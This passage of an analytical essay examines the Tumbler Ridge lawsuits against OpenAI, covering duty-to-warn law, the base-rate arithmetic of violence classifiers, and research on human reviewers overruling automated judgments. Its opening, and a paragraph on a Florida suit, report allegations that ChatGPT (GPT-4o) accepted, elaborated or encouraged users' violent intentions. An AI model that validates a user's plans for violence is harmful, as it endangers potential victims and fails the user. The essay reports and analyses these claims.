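The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting Van Rootselaar. They also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, because GPT-4o, the model she used, accepted and elaborated her violent thoughts when it should have challenged them. In a court filing reported on 7 December, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, cites the company's claim that ChatGPT refused her requests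 more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

Those figures may help OpenAI against the claim that its product was defective, but they raise questions about its review process. They are totals, so they don't show how many refusals came from the second account. If many did, it is unclear why they didn't lead a reviewer to that account before the shooting.

OpenAI's first defence was that the cases belong in Canada. In a motion of 2 September, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company noted that the victims, police, mental health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to testify. It had filed dozens of such motions by 18 September, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

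The individual plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was in California. They also said that some families could recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful death rules. Each side is partly right about where the evidence is, because the records of the guns and the police visits are in Canada, while the people who can explain why OpenAI did not call the police are mostly in San Francisco. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had apparently not decided the question by early December.

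On 18 November OpenAI asked her to dismiss all 41 cases on other grounds. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. The free-speech argument has some academic support: Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University School of Law told Brumfiel that he doubts lawsuits like these are the right way to regulate speech. But the argument seems to apply mainly to what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, since OpenAI's decision not to call the RCMP was not part of any conversation with her.

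On 3 December Corley largely rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the conversations secret, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but she noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, an American law restricting the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. She allowed redactions of tactical and operational guidance on making weapons.

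According to Bot Mutiny, the order required the plaintiffs to publish, on 8 December, complaints and briefs that quote the conversations. The complete logs remain sealed while the two sides negotiate over redactions, so the order is narrower than headlines about releasing the chat logs suggest. The quotations may show whether Van Rootselaar wrote about a real place or real people in June 2025, which matters a good deal for the legal argument. But one side chose them, so the full logs would be better evidence of what reviewers saw.

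### Does reading a conversation create a duty to warn?

American law does not normally require people to warn strangers that someone else may harm them. The best-known exception comes from Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff.

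The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers held him briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. The hospital's head of psychiatry then ordered that nobody take further steps to detain him. No one warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her about two months after he spoke to the psychologist.

The court held that when a therapist concludes, or by the standards of his profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, he must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

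The case resembles Tumbler Ridge because in both, a superior allegedly stopped a subordinate who wanted to do more. But the psychologist had already called the police, which some of OpenAI's employees only recommended doing, and the call didn't save her.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relied on this line of California law in a 29 October filing. He argued that OpenAI had a similar responsibility because ChatGPT plays a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. According to McIntyre, OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

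OpenAI may still have a duty even though it is not a psychotherapist. The 1976 ruling based the duty on a relationship and on what the therapist knew or should have known, and California courts have since found special relationships in other settings. In 2018, the state's supreme court held that universities have a duty to protect students from foreseeable violence during classroom activities. A California statute limits psychotherapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, but OpenAI presumably cannot claim that protection because it is not a psychotherapist.

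OpenAI has a better argument if Van Rootselaar never identified a target. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), the county had released a teenager who said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood but didn't say which one. He killed a boy within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the local police or parents, because the threat was not aimed at an identifiable victim. A user who described shootings in general terms would be closer to that teenager than to Poddar. The plaintiffs may be trying to address this problem by alleging that investigators saw a threat to "real people".

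The comparison with therapy also fails because Van Rootselaar confided in a chatbot, while people she had never met judged whether she was dangerous. They were reading text and could not ask her what she meant. Tarasoff's killer confided in a professional who could question him and who judged the danger himself. Stacey has to combine ChatGPT's relationship with the user and the reviewers' knowledge of the danger into a single duty belonging to OpenAI. A court could accept that, since a company acts through its products as well as its staff, but doing so would extend the 1976 decision considerably.

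Reviewing conversations might also create a duty because courts sometimes hold that people who take on the task of protecting others must do it carefully, even if they had no obligation to start. Usually this applies only if the failed effort increased the danger or someone relied on it. The residents of Tumbler Ridge can hardly have relied on a review they had never heard of, and reading the conversations did not put them in more danger than ignoring the conversations would have. The plaintiffs could argue that the ban did harm because it stopped OpenAI from monitoring a user who already worried its staff. That argument seems weak, because she was soon using ChatGPT through another account.

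Under current law, the claim that OpenAI had to warn somebody looks uncertain. It would be considerably stronger if the June conversations pointed to the school or to particular people.

### Would liability punish companies that look?

According to Law360, a woman suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI denies that it knew the gunman's plans or had a duty to warn. Florida's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting.

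OpenAI can't as easily claim ignorance over Tumbler Ridge, because its employees read the conversations and argued about them. If it wins in Florida because nobody at the company knew, but loses in California because somebody did, the easiest lesson for other companies would be to read fewer conversations. In an iNews24 column, *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), the Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon describes the paradox that a company that looks for danger may bear more responsibility than one that looks at nothing.

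Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that holding companies liable for what they fail to report would encourage them to monitor their users more closely, and that low reporting thresholds could expose harmless people to police investigations "or worse".

Which of them is right depends on how courts define the duty. If companies are liable only for dangers their staff noticed, they have a reason to notice fewer. Extending liability to dangers a careful company should have noticed gives them a reason to read more conversations and report more people. The rule for therapists covers both what they concluded and what they should have concluded, so a version of it for chatbot companies might produce the surveillance Geist worries about.

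Some evidence suggests that requiring companies to report only what they know about need not stop them from looking. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but not to search for it. OpenAI searches anyway, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the national clearing house for the first half of 2026. Violence is a harder case, because hash-matching can identify a known illegal image but not a user's intentions. The law on child abuse material also protects companies from most liability for the reports they make. Similar protection for honest reports of violence would give companies one less reason to keep quiet, but also one less reason to be careful about whom they report.

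Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. OpenAI may well have followed its process exactly in June 2025, but it later changed that process. Geist wants companies to publish their standards for escalating cases, along with yearly totals of their reports to the police. The Canadian law clinic CIPPIC points out that companies decide for themselves whether to report, with no enforceable consequences when they get it wrong. Publishing the standards would not change that directly, but it would let outsiders object to a bad rule before someone got hurt.

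Jeong therefore thinks the court should examine the threshold itself. A company's decision that a conversation fell short of its own standard does not show that the standard satisfied the law. Jeong also recommends that companies settle in advance who makes the decision and on what criteria, and record the reasons and approvals in a form nobody can alter. Such a record would quickly show whether Lehane had any part in the decision about Van Rootselaar.

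## Why most flags for violence are false and some restorations are still dangerous

Most people whose accounts AI companies flag for violence will almost certainly never attack anyone, unlike the user in the Tumbler Ridge case. This would be true even with an excellent classifier, because dangerous users are so rare that if it wrongly flags a tiny share of the harmless ones, these false positives far outnumber the dangerous users it catches. A reviewer who restores most flagged accounts is therefore usually right, but may still let a large share of the dangerous users back in.

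### Bayes' rule

A company can test how often its classifier flags conversations it already knows to be dangerous. The reviewer needs to know the reverse, how likely a flagged user is to be dangerous. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, converts the first probability into the second.

Call the base rate b, the share of dangerous users whom the classifier flags d, and the share of harmless users whom it flags f. Out of N accounts, it rightly flags N × b × d and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f. Precision is the number of right flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

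precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to dangerous people. Its classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It produces 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any flag, there is one dangerous user for every 99,999 harmless ones. The classifier is 900 times as likely to flag a dangerous user as a harmless one (90% against 0.1%), a ratio statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Among flagged users, the odds are therefore 900 to 99,999, or about 1 to 111. A flagged user has a less than 1% chance of being dangerous, even though that is roughly 900 times the chance before the flag.

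*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same formula to the tools that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit violence before trial. If 1% of defendants would commit violence, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for its "high-risk" label to be right half the time. Existing tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. If 2% to 5% of defendants would commit violence, the label from a tool with a ratio of 4 is right 8% to 17% of the time. The hypothetical classifier is far better than these tools at distinguishing dangerous people from harmless ones, but its precision is lower because dangerous people are thousands of times rarer among its users than among defendants.

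Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores does not help. If a company converts its scores into more realistic probabilities but keeps users in the same order, each threshold still flags the same people, so the company needs better evidence about them.

Computer security has the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small network with two break-ins among 100,000 events a day. If the alarm caught every break-in but also went off for one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. For two-thirds to be real, it would have to go off for only about one harmless event in 100,000. Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more real cases. In the chatbot example, catching all 100 dangerous users would raise precision from 0.9% to only 1%, while halving the false flags would nearly double it.

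### How realistic the numbers are

Outsiders don't know what share of flags or police referrals concern a real danger. OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 doesn't show this, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline to measure it by.

A false-flag rate of 0.1% per account is probably optimistic. If a classifier's mistakes were independent, it would have to wrongly flag only about one message in a million to achieve that rate on accounts that send 1,000 messages each.

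Some published results are much worse. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts. Several language models flagged between a fifth and a half of them, although Gemini 3.5 flagged under 6%. A company looking only for planned violence could set a much stricter threshold for flagging, but it would then miss more of it. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found this trade-off across the models it tested as moderators. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. Both models are small, and a company would presumably use a better one.

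Test results can also make a classifier look far more precise than it will be in use. If developers tested the invented classifier on 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless accounts, it would flag 900 of the dangerous accounts and one of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99.9%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, warns that precision on a balanced set like this is a poor guide to how many wrong flags moderators will see when harm is rare. It therefore also calculates precision for cases where 1%, 5% or 10% of content is harmful, though even 1% is a thousand times the base rate in the example.

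Some users also get more false flags than others. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million users write crime fiction and are no more dangerous than anyone else, but the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them. They would then account for half of all false flags. About 1 in 5,600 flags on crime writers would be correct, compared with about 1 in 57 flags on everyone else. Pollanen describes a similar effect in policing, where harmless people in heavily policed areas build up records that look like signs of danger. Checking whether a user really is a novelist is therefore worth a reviewer's time, although anyone can claim to be one.

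### A reviewer who is right 99.8% of the time

Suppose the company bans every flagged account automatically and a reviewer then examines each ban. The reviewer recognises 80% of the dangerous users and clears 95% of the harmless ones. About 9,500 harmless users get their accounts back and 500 stay banned. Of the 90 dangerous users, 72 stay banned and 18 get their accounts back.

About 99.8% of these restorations are right, but the reviewer has also restored 18 of the 90 dangerous users the classifier caught. Including the 10 the classifier never flagged, 28 of the original 100 dangerous users can use the service.

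The 99.8% is weak evidence of the reviewer's skill. Someone who restored every account without reading anything would be right 99.1% of the time. The careful reviewer's overall accuracy is lower, about 95%, because they also wrongly uphold 500 bans. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, explain that when one class is very rare and accuracy is the only goal, treating every case as the common class is often the right thing to do. This is a good reason not to judge a review team by accuracy.

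The share of dangerous users let back in is also not enough by itself, because a reviewer who never restored anyone would score perfectly on it and leave 10,000 harmless people banned. Merging the two kinds of error into a single number doesn't help either. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested how well language models spot employees who threaten their own company. Two models had the same F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases caught, but one escalated three people and the other 41.

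Even the bans that the reviewer upholds are mostly mistaken, since 500 of the 572 users who stay banned are harmless. If the company referred all 572 to the police, about seven in eight referrals would be wrong.

A company can also count its restorations much more easily than the dangerous users it lets back in. It usually learns that a restored user was dangerous only if the person is arrested or reveals something on the service. It never learns what the users it keeps out would have done with their accounts. Pollanen discusses a similar gap in courts, which can observe reoffending only among the defendants they release.

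### When a small chance of danger justifies a ban

Whether 0.9% is enough for a ban depends on how bad the two errors are. Let p be the chance that the user is dangerous, C_FP the cost of banning a harmless user and C_FN the cost of restoring a dangerous one. Keeping the ban has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and lifting it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The company should keep the ban when the first is smaller, which is when

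p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

It can make sense to ban someone who is probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

In the invented service, the flagged accounts include 111 harmless users for every dangerous one. A flag alone justifies a ban only if a wrongful restoration does more than about 111 times as much harm as a wrongful ban. Most people would surely accept 111 wrongful bans to prevent one death. But many dangerous users would never carry out an attack, and some would carry it out without a chatbot, so banning a dangerous user would not always prevent a death.

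After the review, there are about 7 harmless users for every dangerous one among the upheld bans, and about 528 among the restorations. The company should therefore follow the reviewer if a wrongful restoration does between 7 and 528 times as much harm as a wrongful ban. If the ratio is above 528, the company should not restore anyone based on this reviewer's verdict, and if it is below 7, the company should lift even the bans that the reviewer upheld.

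C_FN should include only the harm that a ban would prevent. Elkan warns that people easily measure costs from different baselines, and counting a whole attack as the cost of a restoration would be this kind of mistake if the attack would have happened anyway. In their general version of the rule, Ling and Sheng subtract whatever cost remains after a correct decision. A ban may not prevent the harm, because a banned user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did, or switch to another company's chatbot. If a ban prevents only half the harm, the break-even ratio on a flag alone rises from 111 to 222, and if it prevents a tenth, the ratio rises to about 1,100.

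Harmless users can open new accounts too, so a wrongful ban hurts them less. But they are presumably less willing to evade a ban, and they would still lose their saved conversations.

Other responses need different thresholds. Pollanen cites legal scholars who put the probability needed to jail someone before trial well above 50%. Losing access to a chatbot is much milder than jail, so a much lower probability can justify a ban, and the threshold for a police referral is probably somewhere in between. Reading the account for ten minutes takes away some of the user's privacy but does little other harm, and a 0.9% chance of serious violence seems ample reason to do it.

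A chatbot company could also leave a flagged account open and watch for further signs, although this is a poor choice if the user may be about to commit violence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes similar waiting-time policies for computer networks, where acting on every alarm costs too much but ignoring alarms makes the system useless.

### Adding a second reviewer

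Suppose the company restores an account only if two equally skilled reviewers both clear it. If their errors are independent, they both miss a dangerous user 4% of the time (20% of 20%), so dangerous restorations fall from 18 to about 4. But they both clear a harmless user only about 90% of the time (95% of 95%), so wrongful bans rise from 500 to about 975.

When both reviewers must agree to restore an account, the company wrongly bans about 33 more people for each dangerous restoration it prevents. Letting either reviewer restore an account alone reduces wrongful bans but allows more dangerous restorations.

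| Who can restore an account | Dangerous users restored, of 90 | Harmless users still banned, of about 10,000 | Share of restorations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software restores everyone | 90 | 0 | 99.1% |
| One reviewer | 18 | 500 | 99.8% |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 4 | 975 | 99.96% |
| Either of two reviewers | 32 | 25 | 99.7% |

In practice, the two reviewers' errors are seldom independent. They read the same conversations under the same policy, and if a message is missing from the file, neither will see it. The second reviewer may also look less hard after learning that a colleague has already cleared the user. Both spend most of their time on false flags. Axelsson expected that if most alarms were false, they would "teach" a security officer to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate. Two reviewers who have both learned to ignore flags will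 tend to dismiss the same cases.

Some dangerous users are also harder to recognise. Suppose 18 of the 90 write so guardedly that each reviewer would restore them 80% of the time, while each would restore the other 72 only 5% of the time. One reviewer still restores 18 of the 90 on average. If two reviewers must agree, they restore about 12, nearly all from the guarded group, even if neither knows the other's decision. To catch more of that group, a second reviewer probably needs different information, such as older conversations or a report from someone who knows the user.

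### Two minutes or ten

One reviewer needs about 336 hours to review the 10,090 flags at two minutes each, or about 1,682 hours at ten minutes each. If the flags arrive over a month and each reviewer works 140 hours on them, the company needs two or three reviewers at the faster pace and 12 at the slower one. A service with a billion accounts and the same rates would need about 240 reviewers at the faster pace and 1,200 at the slower one.

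OpenAI seems to have far fewer people than that for such cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. While resisting a demand from The New York Times for user conversations, OpenAI said it planned to detect safety problems with fully automated systems. Only serious misuse and critical risks might then reach a "small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". A small team can keep up if the threshold is high enough, but it will then miss more dangerous users.

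More reading time may still be worthwhile. The extra eight minutes per case add about 1,345 hours. If they raised the share of dangerous users whom the reviewer recognises from 80% to 90%, the company would keep out nine more of them. That is about 150 hours for each user, or roughly a month of one person's work, which seems a small effort if even a few of the nine would have used the service to hurt someone.

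A second reviewer has to read only the 9,518 cases that the first wants to restore. At two minutes each, that takes about 317 hours, or 22 hours for each dangerous restoration prevented if the two reviewers' errors are independent. With the guarded users described above, the figure rises to about 50 hours. A second review takes less staff time than slower reading, but it leaves more harmless users banned, whereas slower reading might reduce both kinds of error.

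The company could also combine the two speeds. If a two-minute look settled nine cases in ten and the rest got ten more minutes, the reviews would take about 504 hours in total. But guarded users are the most likely to pass the quick look.

### Banned users can appeal, but people in danger usually can't

Banned users can appeal, but the people a restored user might hurt usually don't know that the account exists or that the company banned and then restored it. Doe was an exception because the user had copied her on his emails.

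Even someone who does know can only file a report. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says the company will, "as appropriate", tell people whether it acted on their report. For British users, OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing reports, appeals and complaints. But OpenAI follows up only if it needs more information or has more to share, so the person who filed the report may hear nothing.

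Suppose all 572 users who are still banned appeal, and a new reviewer decides their cases with the same skill as the first and independent errors. The new reviewer restores 475 of the 500 harmless users, which is a large benefit, but also about 14 of the 72 dangerous ones, raising the number of dangerous users restored from 18 to about 32. Letting either of two reviewers restore an account would have the same result, so the company may have adopted that rule without realizing it.

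Appeals also give the company a lopsided picture of its mistakes. Harmless users complain when the company bans them, but dangerous users have no reason to report that it wrongly restored their accounts. A company that learns mainly from complaints will tend to conclude that it is too strict.

Rechecking a random sample of restored accounts would do little to correct this, because a sample of 500 would contain about one dangerous user on average. The company would probably find more by rechecking the restored accounts that the classifier had scored highest and any that outsiders had reported.

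## How well people overrule automated judgments

The reviewer in the invented service was fairly skilled, but real reviewers may do better or worse. The closest evidence comes from experiments and from people who check software's judgments in other jobs, such as bail judges, child-protection staff and doctors. Many of them make decisions worse when they overrule the software. Those who improve on it mostly seem to have relevant information that the software lacks.

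### Missing rare dangers

Nearly all the people whose conversations a violence reviewer reads are harmless. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) says that making targets rarer can by itself raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%.

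Experts, too, can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists at a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in everyday work but 12% in the session, according to a summary of the study, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

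People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees angry messages about former partners every day and a plan for a school shooting once a year might similarly be more likely to miss the plan.

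People can miss a target because they cannot tell it apart from everything else, or because they demand a lot of evidence before they report one. Psychologists measure these separately, as sensitivity and criterion. Let H be the share of dangerous users whom a reviewer recognises and F the share of harmless users whom the reviewer mistakes for dangerous. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle:

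sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

For the invented reviewer, H is 80% and F is 5%, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.5 and a criterion of 0.4. Suppose the criterion rises to 0.8 after months of harmless cases, while sensitivity stays the same. H then falls to 67% and F to 2%. The reviewer now restores about 30 of the 90 dangerous users, up from 18, but wrongly upholds only about 205 bans, down from 500. Total mistakes fall by more than half, so a company that judged the reviewer by accuracy would think the work had improved.

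Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose sharply, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than the pooled figure, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

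The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every attempt whether they were right. Most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there, which presumably strengthened people's expectation of finding nothing next time. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time can shift the other way, counting milder examples as clear ones become rarer.

It is therefore hard to predict whether account reviewers would become more suspicious or more inclined to clear people. Deciding whether a conversation is threatening is arguably closer to classifying than to searching an image, and reviewers seldom learn what a user went on to do. Both factors would tend to make them too suspicious. But the feedback they do get may come largely from successful appeals, which would make them more inclined to clear people.

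Training can also change how much evidence people need before they report a target. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short period of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets later, when targets were rare. A company could try this by giving reviewers regular practice on conversations from known attackers. It could also overdo the training. In a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to see cancer.

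### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

In most of those experiments, people searched without help, whereas a reviewer starts with the classifier's output and may trust it too much or too little.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgment despite available evidence that it is wrong. A reviewer might uphold a ban on a novelist because the classifier flagged the account, or overlook a threat because the classifier flagged something else. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives the example of airline pilots who rely on automated cues instead of looking for problems themselves. It cites evidence that complex tasks and time pressure may make the bias worse, while having to answer for the decision reduces it.

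They also describe a natural experiment in Maryland, where human errors had produced some wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges were more likely to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly lenient for a violent offence, but tended to discount one that was mistakenly harsh. Because people rather than software made these mistakes, this is evidence of deference to official recommendations in general. It also suggests that the deference can be lopsided, so a reviewer might accept a wrong "low risk" label more readily than a wrong "high risk" one.

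Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's good judgment after seeing it make a mistake. In five studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015, *Algorithm Aversion*) had participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even though it forecast better than the person and some of them had just seen it do so. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

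Because most flags are false, people who review violence flags repeatedly see the classifier make mistakes. If they react as Dietvorst's participants did, they will trust it less than they should.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where the right answer already exists, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Account reviewers do both kinds of task when they check the existing record for whether a user asked for weapon-building instructions and then predict whether that user will attack someone. The same reviewer might therefore defer to the software on the first question and dismiss it on the second.

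The way software presents its output also affects people's decisions. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even though the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation lessens the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who can partly blame the algorithm. Showing a reviewer "recommended action: restore" might have a similar effect, even if the score beside it is the same.

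### Adding a person to an AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of experiments in which people worked with AI. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

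On average, people and automated systems together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. That shortfall was 0.27 for tasks in which people chose from fixed options, as a reviewer does when upholding or lifting a ban.

The average covers very different results, depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

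Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing if half were fake. With the AI they reached 69%, so their overrides made the result less accurate than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

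Account review is probably more like judging someone's honesty from a few paragraphs than like recognising a bird. Whether OpenAI's reviewers are more like the hotel readers or the bird watchers depends on whether they would beat its classifiers working alone, which outsiders do not know. AI has improved greatly since June 2023, so people are now less likely to judge better than AI when both work from the same text.

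Showing people the model's confidence or an explanation of its judgment made no significant difference across these experiments. But the experiments predate today's reasoning models, which can write a fluent page on why a user is dangerous or harmless. Such a page might help a reviewer find the message that settles the case, or it might persuade the reviewer of a wrong answer.

Dividing the work between a person and an AI might be better than having the person check the AI's whole decision. Only three of the experiments assigned each of them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 standard deviations was not statistically significant. In account review, software could search a year of conversations for relevant passages while the person judged what the user meant.

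### Bail judges

Judges' overrides in bail cases have real consequences, unlike those in laboratory studies. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The 62 judges received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, which they were free to ignore. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

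Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. They did not mark individual overrides as right or wrong. A judge may want to release more people than the algorithm's designers did, even if more of them miss court or are arrested again, so it would be unfair to call an override wrong just because the released defendant did either.

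Pollanen's calculations show that court risk scores are poor at picking out violent defendants, but 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% would have done better by making their overrides at random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct among defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They were about as experienced as their colleagues and overrode it about as often, in similar cases, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues think these judges made better use of facts that the score left out. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

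The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. Reviewers at a chatbot company could easily react the same way after an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

### The missing outcomes

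Nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have missed court or committed a new crime if the judge had released them. Because of this missing-outcome problem, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate part of the comparison.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would also have released 80. They agree on 70, of whom 9 get into trouble. Of the other 10 the judge releases, 3 get into trouble, so the judge's misconduct rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The judge jailed the other 10 the algorithm would have released, so the records don't show how many of them would have got into trouble. The algorithm's rate could be anywhere from 11% (9 out of 80) if none would have, to 24% (19 out of 80) if all would have. The judge could therefore be better or worse than the algorithm.

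Because of the same uncertainty in the real data, if Angelova and colleagues assumed only the best and worst cases for detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues estimated how detained defendants would have behaved if released, using the fact that, within a shift, chance largely determined which judge heard a case. Lenient and strict judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the lenient ones released many people whom the strict ones would have detained. Suppose judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct from 15% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 16%. Extending that trend suggests a rate of about 17% if judges released them all. The researchers repeated this at many score cutoffs to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

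The finding that 90% of judges did worse assumes that those lines were extended correctly and that judges were trying to prevent misconduct, as the law requires, rather than pursuing some other goal. Neither assumption seems to be a serious problem, because the results were similar when the researchers used other methods of extrapolation and when they counted only arrests for violent crimes.

A chatbot company has the same problem with the users it bans. It also has a harder time than a court learning about the users it lets back in, because courts at least record missed hearings and arrests.

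Companies could copy the bail study by assigning flags to reviewers at random and comparing lenient reviewers with strict ones. For violence, though, bad outcomes are probably too rare for this to work. In the invented service, about one in 530 users restored by a reviewer who recognises 80% of dangerous users is dangerous, compared with about one in 1,060 for a reviewer who recognises 90%. By a standard calculation, each reviewer would have to restore about 25,000 users for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if it later learned of every dangerous user.

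One way to avoid the problem of missing outcomes is to plant cases with known answers in the queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. But it is hard to find enough realistic conversations from people who really were dangerous.

### Child-protection screeners

Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better than most of the bail judges, though researchers measured the two groups' success differently. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. If the tool rates a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

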